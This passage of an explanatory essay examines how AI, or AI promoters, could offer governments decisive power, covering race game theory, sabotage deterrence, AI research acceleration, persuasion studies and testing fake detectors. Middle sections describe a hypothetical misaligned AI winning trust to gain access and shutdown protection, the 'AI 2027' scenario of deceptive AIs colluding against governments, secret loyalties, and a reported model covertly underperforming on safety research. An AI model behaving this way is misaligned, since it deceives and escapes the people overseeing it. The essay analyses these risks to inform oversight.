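Someone who expects AI to bring only gradual military gains can reject the first assumption, and with it the whole argument. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest against the largest promises, because the more decisive the promised advantage, the more reason rivals have to attack and the worse a loss of control would be.

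### Would countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence does not put rival governments in a prisoner's dilemma, as a dubious device can, because building it could be fatal to the builder. They model it as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With their illustrative numbers, the United States would get these results. (Their own table seems to print each pair of numbers in reverse, so the order here follows their text.)

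| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both countries out of a race.

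But being left behind is scored at 0, almost as good as racing, at 1. If a Chinese lead would threaten America's survival, as the first assumption implies, 0 is far too high. If the score were −100, the United States would need to be about 93 per cent sure that China was holding back before holding back itself. If a race between the two were nearly as disastrous, at −90, it would need to be only about 56 per cent sure. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to take part in a race that might kill everybody.

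Katzke and Futerman give an example of how hard this could be. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally fatal to the country, they will build superintelligence, even though it might end humanity.

Inspectors would also have to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because such a project would need the largest data centres. They concede that this would become harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less computing power. Commercial companies also make it harder, since the model they are training to sell to businesses may also be their next step towards superintelligence.

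### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, though two of them have urged the government for years to spend more on military AI. A compound full of chips in the American desert would be visible by satellite and impossible to defend against the fastest missiles. Burying it would add several years and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to finish.

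*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each country should be able to wreck any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner a strategic monopoly. The plan does not rely on governments trusting each other. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country would begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the AI's training, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if all else failed. The paper argues that the great powers are already more or less in this position.

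One objection is that a rival may not know when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a data centre looks the same from space whether its AI is answering customers or redesigning itself. A country could attack too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or attack too late. Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did not end Iran's enrichment programme.

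Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training an AI often goes wrong by itself, so sabotage could pass for an accident. This makes sabotage easier to hide but weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a failure on bad luck will try again. They therefore want countries to make clear in advance what they would attack, and to use the threat to obtain inspections. They dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development as ineffective because nobody could verify it, but their plan also needs a reliable way to see what a rival is building.

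### A slowdown under inspection

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an agreement under which everyone would slow AI development together. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, companies publish their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Axios for *First look* that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Outsiders could then check their work.

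The plan is based on doubts about what winning the race would achieve. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to use that lead to slow down and make the AI safe. Even if a company built a safe superintelligence, a tiny group of people would control it.

Semafor reports that people who favour faster development reject the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Publishing all research would also help any country that refused to sign the deal or secretly broke it, though it would make cheating harder to hide from rivals. The political obstacles may be worse. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, tension with China, and an administration that had only just accepted AI safety as a concern. Kokotajlo replied that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. Lawfare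 reports that in a later podcast he explained why he had already revised his estimate of the plan's chances.

The group has since forecast faster progress than in the scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, two years before the deal in the scenario. They called for an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown. But officials who believe that such power is only a year away may decide to speed up instead, so a warning can have the same effect as a sales pitch.

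### How much faster is AI making AI research?

Most promises of a decisive lead depend on AI speeding up its own development, so evidence of that speed-up matters more than any speech about China. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

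METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks suggested 1.9, but the result fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

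By contrast, in October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, found no significant speed-up in the laboratory's own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

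Both statements could be true, because a laboratory can rely heavily on AI and still progress at its old rate if its problems are getting harder. The statements also served different purposes, since a safety report that finds runaway progress invites regulation, while an interview about rapid progress attracts customers and staff. A government that had seen only one of them would have thought the matter more settled than it is.

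Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as strong evidence that events were moving faster than they had expected. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings on how quickly AI is automating AI research, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he thinks that forecast goes too far. To become superhuman in other fields, an AI may need data that people can gather only slowly, and METR's study contains no evidence about that. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up.

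AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, and superintelligence within a few years is a serious possibility that governments should plan for. The promise that one country would then hold an unbeatable lead has much weaker support. METR's estimate shows that Anthropic is moving faster, but not that others won't follow. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the AI itself.

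### Claims about models nobody else can use

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but the boldest claims are often about unreleased models. The company decides who may use these models and which results to publish. Outsiders can check some of a model's outputs, such as a mathematical proof, without access to the model. But the evidence of how fast a company is progressing is only in its internal records, which are valuable to competitors.

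Even METR could not publish its full case. It writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable motive. METR had also secured the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material. This secrecy is much better than Aldo Bonassoli's because qualified people were given access and could report their conclusions, though the public still has to take their word for the reasons.

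METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it, so publishing all of it would not have settled the matter.

Some of this uncertainty disappears by the time the public hears a claim. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public version expressed more certainty than the evidence supported and, if anything, made the speed-up sound smaller. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed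 up METR's finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Nobody lied, but an official who read only that summary would not know that the figure might be 1.3.

### Laboratories as targets

AI laboratories also receive offers of outsized power, because they are known to need enormous amounts of money and computing power. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. A jury later convicted him of stealing billions from FTX's customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. These terms limited what a dishonest investor could do, even though Anthropic had not discovered the fraud.

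An honest offer can also be less firm than it sounds. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI built data centres filled with Nvidia's chips. A letter of intent is not a binding contract. An AI company that borrows or signs long leases because it expects an investment like this may be unable to refuse if the investor later asks for different terms.

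The largest offer a government could make to an AI company would be its exclusive backing. In the AI Manhattan Project that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the government would use its emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a single site. The company that ran the site would have more computing power than any competitor. In return, the government could decide who worked there, what the AI was for and whether a safety test could delay it. In July 2025 the Pentagon instead divided its support among Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, awarding each a contract worth up to $200 million.

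A laboratory's leaders might accept exclusive backing because they feared that a less careful competitor would take it. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies already justify the race this way, each seeing themselves as the lesser evil. The problem is worse because one overconfident company is enough to start the project, even if the others hold back, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. An AI system could also offer its own developer a lead over everyone else, and it would have more information about the company's needs than any outside investor.

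### The shopping app with people inside

The start-up Nate shows how investors can pay for AI that isn't there. The company promised that its app would buy a product from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to fill in the forms. It raised more than $40 million from backers including the well-known technology investors Coatue and Forerunner Ventures. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They allege that he told investors the app rarely needed human help, when the share of purchases it completed automatically was "effectively zero". According to the indictment, hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre typed in the orders.

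An indictment doesn't prove these accusations. If they are true, the trick closely resembles the one that Dennis Montgomery's employees described, in which people secretly did the software's work. An investor who tried the app would have received the product whether software or a person placed the order. The share of orders completed without a person could have exposed the trick, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to that figure, even among employees, and called it a trade secret.

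Nate's alleged lie was about what its product could already do, and company records could prove or disprove it. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage" is a forecast. He could be wrong without having deceived anyone, and no audit of his records would reveal the mistake. Many pitches to governments contain both kinds of statement, such as a claim about what an unreleased model can do today followed by a prediction of the power it will bring. Fraud law can punish a company that knowingly lies about the model, but it gives a government almost no protection against a sincere but mistaken prediction.

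## Could an AI system make such an offer itself, and would it work?

Nate's investors allegedly paid for AI that didn't exist. If an AI system made an offer itself, the gain might be real, and the danger would come from the authority it received in return. There is no publicly known case of an AI offering a government or its own developer power in exchange for authority. The worry rests on an argument about how one might do so, mostly through steps that would look like ordinary good work.

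### How it might happen

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI system to plan its supplies. The system saves money, and officials who check its work find it correct. They give it harder problems, and after a year they trust it because of its record, as they would trust a colleague.

Over the same year, the minister asks the system about a rival's missiles, next year's budget and a speech to the party, and the system learns from these questions what the minister wants and fears. A human promoter would have to infer this from published strategies and gossip.

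The system then proposes a gain that fits, such as a defence against the rival's missiles within 18 months. To build it, the system asks for classified test data, many more chips and permission to run experiments without waiting for approval each time.

Every statement in this proposal could be true. A well-behaved AI might make the same proposal with the same requests, because more chips and fewer delays would speed up the work. Testing the missile defence would not distinguish a well-behaved AI from a deceptive one, since the defence works in both cases. The bent ruler exposed the sniffer planes because the device was fake, whereas any deception here concerns what the AI will later do with its access.

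Bengio and colleagues explain why a misaligned AI might want such access. Whatever its final goal, it will probably make more progress towards it if it stays switched on and has more control over its surroundings. Until robots are common and dexterous, it also needs people to run the power stations and factories it depends on. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, it only has to influence the leaders, who direct everyone else. In one of their examples, an AI persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. The AI might build trust for a long time and then nudge someone who was already choosing between two options.

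This argument depends on an AI having such goals, hiding them and planning over months or years. Experiments have shown some of these behaviours. Bengio and colleagues cite several reports of leading models deceiving people when that served a goal, though researchers often designed the situations to bring out the deception. Deceiving someone in a short experiment is much easier than carrying out a year-long plan in a real institution.

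### The offer in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the most detailed story of such an offer in *AI 2027*. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and concede that much of it is guesswork. The story helps to show whether the steps fit together, but it is not evidence that any of them will happen.

In the version that ends badly, an invented American company, OpenBrain, has a misaligned AI called Agent-5. Late in 2027, Agent-5 argues to its oversight committee that with more autonomy it could develop very profitable products, help with military research and win the arms race against China. It supports this with impressive prototypes and reassuring safety evidence, all of which it has prepared itself. The committee is under time pressure because a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. It agrees and keeps its monitoring system, but much weaker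 AI models do most of the monitoring.

Cabinet members and generals then start consulting Agent-5 for hours every day. It passes hints between them about who might support whose project. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises to deliver weapons that can counter them within a few months. The officers put aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Each government fears what the other will acquire, like two countries bidding for the same dubious device. But in this case the two AIs doing the selling later make a deal with each other at the expense of both governments.

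The story makes this look easy partly because Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. The committee had also decided months earlier that the AI was probably safe. In the alternative ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who add expertise and reduce groupthink. So even in a story with a very capable AI, one vote by ten people greatly changes the outcome.

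### A leader with nobody else to turn to

Some leaders might want the AI's help against their own country's institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI systems that could do all of their work would remove that limit, so an offer of such help would be unusually attractive to someone who wants to rule alone.

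Most of Forethought's report is about AI that obeys the leader, but it also considers a leader who unknowingly uses a misaligned system to stage a coup. Forethought expects that such a coup might succeed only until the AI seized power itself. The leader would then be in a very weak position, because a president who has replaced human soldiers with the AI's robots has nobody to send to cut the power to a data centre.

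The AI might also be working for someone else. Forethought describes "secret loyalties", in which a system appears to serve an institution while advancing the interests of, for example, an executive at the company that built it. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, but much easier once AI systems did most of the work of building new ones. An official who receives an AI's offer may therefore have to find out who trained it, as well as what it wants.

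### How an AI differs from a human fraudster

Confidence tricksters let a victim win a little before taking everything, but they have to pay for those early wins. An AI gives up nothing by succeeding early, and its successes can be worth a great deal to the client. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that the system is competent but not what it will do when it has more power. Suppose an honest system gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and so does a misaligned system that is waiting for its chance. After 100 right answers, the odds that the client has the honest system are exactly what they were at the start.

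An official could easily confuse an AI system's good work with good character, because a human colleague's long record of good work is usually some evidence of good character. A record in one field can also make a system seem authoritative in another, even though planning supplies well for a year doesn't show that it can judge a rival's missiles.

An AI can also talk to many officials at once, telling the finance minister about savings and the general about weapons. Approaching more people makes both success and exposure more likely. Suppose it makes an improper proposal to 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of accepting and a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and the chance that at least one reports it is the same. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that trying to persuade people risks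 leaking part of the plan. The risk of exposure is much smaller if each official hears only reasonable advice, since there is nothing to report.

An institution can see more of an AI's dealings than of a fraudster's. Nobody recorded what Aldo Bonassoli told Elf's managers over lunch, but a ministry can keep every conversation its officials have with an AI. If the system told the finance minister that a project was cheap and the general that it needed unlimited funds, someone who compared the two records would notice. Forethought recommends sharing such records with several trusted groups and buying AI for critical systems from several developers, so that their models can monitor one another. Elf would have struggled to find a second inventor of sniffer planes to check Bonassoli's claims, but officials can check an AI's claims with a competitor's model.

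These advantages disappear if nobody independent reads the records. Other models may also be poor judges if one laboratory is far ahead, or if the models have the same flaws. Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems with different goals might still cooperate if doing so benefited them at people's expense.

Officials also rely on an AI to tell them what is possible, and its answers can mislead them even when no one has asked it for an offer. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when matched tasks were presented as research into AI capabilities. A government that used this work to judge how much safety research could achieve would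 have been too pessimistic.

### How persuasive is AI?

Someone still has to accept the offer, and researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness in large experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, one of two 2025 studies that compared AI with ordinary people, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the debates that didn't end in a tie. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

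Schoenegger and colleagues tested deception too, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants took a quiz that paid for correct answers while a persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. In both cases, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who could earn a bonus for persuading.

To find out what makes an AI persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, which suggests that Salvi's result may not be typical. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect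 from 8.3 points to 10.6, but also made its claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others.

These experiments tested tailored wording, but none tested an offer of something the listener already wanted. Choosing arguments to suit a voter's age and party may achieve little, but a minister who badly wants a missile defence has a much stronger reason to listen to a system that promises one.

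*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled persuaders and reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

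| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
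| AI | An instruction to use facts and evidence | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims had a larger effect. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

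Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

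Other comparisons have been less fair to people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested moved opinions on immigration more than a human advocate did, but the advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video and could not reply to objections.

### Would it work on leaders?

These experiments don't show that an AI could talk a head of government into handing over control. The participants were online survey takers who had agreed to a conversation, usually about an issue where they had little at stake. Moving a slider had no consequences for them, and even the donors risked only £1. A leader has advisers and political opponents, and may have to defend the decision in public. These differences should make a leader harder to persuade.

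But some differences point the other way. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a minister might consult a trusted system every day for years, leaving much less time for its influence to fade. The participants also had no existing relationship with the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that such relationships can make messages unusually effective. Knowledge of the issue offered only limited protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures are not enough to predict how a president would respond.

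Studies of how officials treat computer advice are more relevant, but they test something simpler. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) includes an experiment in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed no sign of trusting an algorithm's recommendation more than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task set in a national security context. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those with the least experience tended to distrust it. This may apply to many ministers, who probably know a little about AI, but the participants were members of the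 public.

In both studies, the computer only gave a recommendation. It did not answer objections, remember the official's ambitions or have a year-long record of successes.

AI companies have tested persuasion too, though not on leaders. OpenAI compared arguments written by its o1 model with people's replies on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. In o1's system card (a safety report published with a model), released in December 2024, it ranked the model around the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. The companies have since disagreed about how to treat the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks tracked under its main safety framework, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

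An AI may not need to be exceptionally persuasive. Elf's managers believed two men with a whining box and a tent. If a system has already solved several of a ministry's hardest problems, officials will believe in it mainly because of those results, and they will argue its case to everyone else. These officials could be honest and far better placed than the AI to win over a sceptical treasury.

### What would make it keep its side?

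Suppose a leader accepts, and the AI delivers the missile defence. The leader has given it data, chips and freedom from some checks, and now must trust it not to use them for anything else. People who make deals can usually rely on courts, on the other side's wish for future business, or on their own ability to retaliate. These protections weaken as one side becomes much stronger.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein formalizes this problem with a model that political scientists use to explain wars. An AI and people have to divide resources worth 1. They can agree on a division or fight for the whole, but fighting destroys a share *d* of the resources. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to people.

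If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys 20 per cent of what is in dispute, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original value from a fight. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4, such as an equal split. This is why most conflicts end in a bargain.

The bargain breaks down if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and a 90 per cent chance next year, and whoever wins this year keeps the 0.8 that is left in both years. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each year, or 1.44 in total. If they make a deal instead, the AI can insist on at least 0.72 next year, because it could expect that much from fighting then. That leaves people with at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, their total would be only 1.28, so they do better by fighting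 now.

People therefore do better by acting while they are stronger, which at this stage may simply mean switching the system off. This would be true even if the AI sincerely intended to keep its promise, because nothing would hold it to the promise next year. The AI can't be sure that the leader will keep their side of the deal either. A leader who has received the missile defence could switch the AI off instead of giving it what was promised, so the AI has a reason to ask for protection against shutdown as part of the deal.

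An offer of outsized power makes the problem worse because what the institution gives in return changes who is stronger. Goldstein compares this to two countries disputing a strategic hill. Whichever gets the hill can use it to take more, so neither can safely give it up. He sees the same difficulty in bargains over whether people can switch an AI off or whether it may improve itself. Access, chips and weaker checks would strengthen an AI relative to the institution that granted them, whereas a fraudster who takes £1 million from a ministry cannot use the money to overpower it.

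In Goldstein's model, the risk of conflict is greatest when power shifts suddenly. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon showing that when power shifts gradually, the two sides can often keep adjusting their agreement and avoid a fight. But a leader could still lose control this way. If the AI's chance of winning a fight rose from 10 to 90 per cent over 20 years, each new agreement could be peaceful and still leave people with less than the last.

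### The case for trading

A misaligned AI might do better by trading than by cheating. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI that cares nothing for people would choose the cheapest way to achieve its goals. His example is an AI that needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft at a lower cost than tolerating it, the AI will pay the market price for the zinc.

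Thompson then makes people weaker. In one case they cannot punish the AI, but it has rivals that are just as strong. If it takes too much, people can move some of their production to a rival's area, so it takes less. In another case there is no rival and no escape. The AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing much. It will tax them rather than take everything if

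*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* is what it can take in each later year after doing so, and *T* is what it could collect in tax every year instead. The AI's patience, *δ*, is the value it puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. If it could take 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 every year, it would choose the tax if *δ* was at least 60 ÷ 90, about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than this because it has no natural lifespan.

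In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to mine more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares little about the future.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that power and bad aims must end in disaster, but it is less reassuring for the leader who took the deal. The AI pays people only when they can punish it or withhold something it wants. In the two intermediate cases, it takes their goods without paying and leaves them just enough to keep working. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat". The leader, who wanted an advantage over rivals, is now ruled by the AI, though this is much better than extinction.

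The result also depends on the AI needing what people produce. Thompson answers that an AI that could do everything better than people might still leave simple work to them and use its own capacity for harder problems. But it would do so only while their work was worth more to it than the land and energy they use. If robots could mine the zinc with fewer resources, people would gain nothing by threatening to stop work.

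An AI may also be less patient than its potential lifespan suggests, because companies often replace a model within months. Bengio and colleagues think that a system that expects to be replaced might have an urgent reason to act against people, even if it isn't certain its plan would work. A patient AI may still be acting in bad faith. In *AI 2027*, the final AI keeps the peace for an unusually long time because waiting makes its eventual takeover more certain.

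Thompson's conditions do help a leader judge what an AI asks for in return. An AI that asks for fewer checks makes itself harder to punish, and one that asks to be the ministry's only supplier removes the ministry's alternatives. A leader who agrees to both gives up most of what would make trading worthwhile for the AI. Asking the AI to deliver first is safer, and an honest system would lose little by agreeing if it could do the work with the access it already had. If it needed more access, the leader would have to decide how much to grant before receiving anything.

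## How can an institution test an offer before committing to it?

An institution can avoid relying on an AI system's word by asking the system to deliver before it receives anything, and can do the same with human promoters. The table lists six checks in the order a ministry or company would use them.

| Check | What it costs | Which error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what the offer predicts | A few days of staff time | Explaining away a bad result, or paying for something that would be useless even if it worked |
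| Take the demonstration out of the promoter's hands | A neutral site and the loan of a device | Hidden helpers, prepared recordings and favourable conditions |
| Run a blind test | One day for a hand-held device, possibly years for a weapon or a drug | Lucky guesses, and operators who steer the result without realising it |
| Appoint reviewers who do not answer to the sponsor | Fees, security clearances and some delay | Flaws that the sponsor has missed or would rather not see |
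| Fix a stopping rule | The risk of abandoning a real device too early | Paying again and again for "one more" attempt |
| Release money or authority in stages | Slower delivery and perhaps a higher price | Losing everything through one misjudgement |

None of these checks requires officials to decide whether the promoter is honest. Iraq could have used all six before it bought thousands of fake bomb detectors.

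### The detector that Iraq bought

The ADE 651, which an Iraqi general defended after it failed in front of a reporter, was an aerial on a plastic handle. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed it could find explosives, drugs or ivory up to a kilometre away, even through walls. It had no battery and supposedly ran on the user's static electricity. The user inserted a card for the substance they wanted to find, walked about and watched which way the aerial swung.

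McCormick sold more than 7,000 of them at prices from $2,500 to $30,000, according to the sentencing judge (Hone, 2013, *R v James McCormick*). Each cost him less than $50. One invoice showed more than $38 million in sales to Iraq over nearly three years, and McCormick acknowledged total sales of more than $50 million.

Bribes explain much of the Iraqi purchase. *R v McCormick*, a post on the legal blog View from LL2, cites an American inspector general's report that Iraq spent $122 million on the devices and that as much as $92 million went back to Iraqi officials. These figures are hard to reconcile with McCormick's own, though middlemen may have charged the ministry far more than he charged them. An Iraqi court later convicted the general, Jihad al-Jabiri, of taking bribes.

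A test can't stop an official who has been bribed to ignore it. In 2008 the Iraqi interior ministry's inspector general investigated the device, found that it did not work and advised against buying it, but the ministry still bought it.

The United Nations force in Lebanon lost much less money. It had bought five of the devices for £46,000 when McCormick's company offered it 80 more. The company declined to provide evidence that they worked and suggested the UN run its own tests. The force tested the device for two days and found it "not fit for purpose". At the same price, the other 80 would have cost about £736,000. Borrowing one device and testing it first would have saved the £46,000 as well.

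### Eight boxes in a ballroom

The most thorough published test is of a similar device, the GT200, which another British company sold to Mexico's armed forces. A Mexican judge had to decide whether its readings counted as evidence against a man accused of drug dealing, and ordered the army to take part in an experiment. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes that experiment. By then the government had bought more than 940 of the devices, at up to 580,000 pesos (about $45,000) each. The army had earlier turned down an offer of a scientific test, saying that its purchase contract did not allow one, a term no buyer should accept.

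The two physicists began by getting the prediction in writing. The army's two trained operators inspected the room, placed eight cardboard boxes wherever they liked and raised any objections they had. One worried that sick neighbours might be taking medicines that would confuse the detector. He also had a table of coffee and soft drinks removed. Both then signed a statement that the conditions were suitable and that the GT200 should be able to find the sample of more than 1,600 stimulant capsules and four bullets.

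In the first round, one soldier hid the sample while everyone watched. The other then searched for it, and the GT200 pointed to the correct box four times out of four. Someone guessing among eight boxes would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this, so an official who saw only this round would have been convinced the device worked.

In the second round, three coin tosses decided which box would hold the sample, and the soldier with the detector waited in another room until the sample was in place. The teams never met between searches. This time the GT200 found the right box in three of 20 searches, when guessing would give 2.5 on average.

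The only important change was what the operator knew. He must have been moving the aerial towards the box he expected it to point to, probably without realising it, since both soldiers seemed to believe in the device. An independent operator would not have been enough, because even an honest one can steer the result. The blind test and the bent ruler that exposed the sniffer planes both worked because the operator did not know the right answer.

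The soldiers offered many excuses during the day. They said that they were tired, that the stairs had left one of them out of breath, and that an envelope that smelled of marijuana might have contaminated the boxes. One said the detector often picked the box next to the right one, but the manual gave its accuracy as two metres, and the boxes were about six metres apart. The signed statement and the successful first round had already answered most of these objections.

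Mochán and Ramírez-Solís departed from their plan by letting the tired soldiers swap roles, so both learned some of the results before the end. This could not have helped them much, because new coin tosses determined the box for each search. The whole experiment took one day.

### How many trials are enough

A device that guesses between two boxes gets ten out of ten once in 1,024 runs of the test:

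(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Adding boxes often takes less work than adding trials. Someone who is guessing is less likely to pick the right box four times in a row from eight boxes than ten times in a row from two.

A worthless device has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the ten-trial test by luck, so a ministry that tests 1,000 such devices should expect about one to pass. It should therefore retest every device that passes. Retries cause the same problem. A promoter who may repeat the test up to 100 times, and needs to pass only once, has about a 9 per cent chance of success with a worthless device. The two sides should fix the number of attempts beforehand and count all of them.

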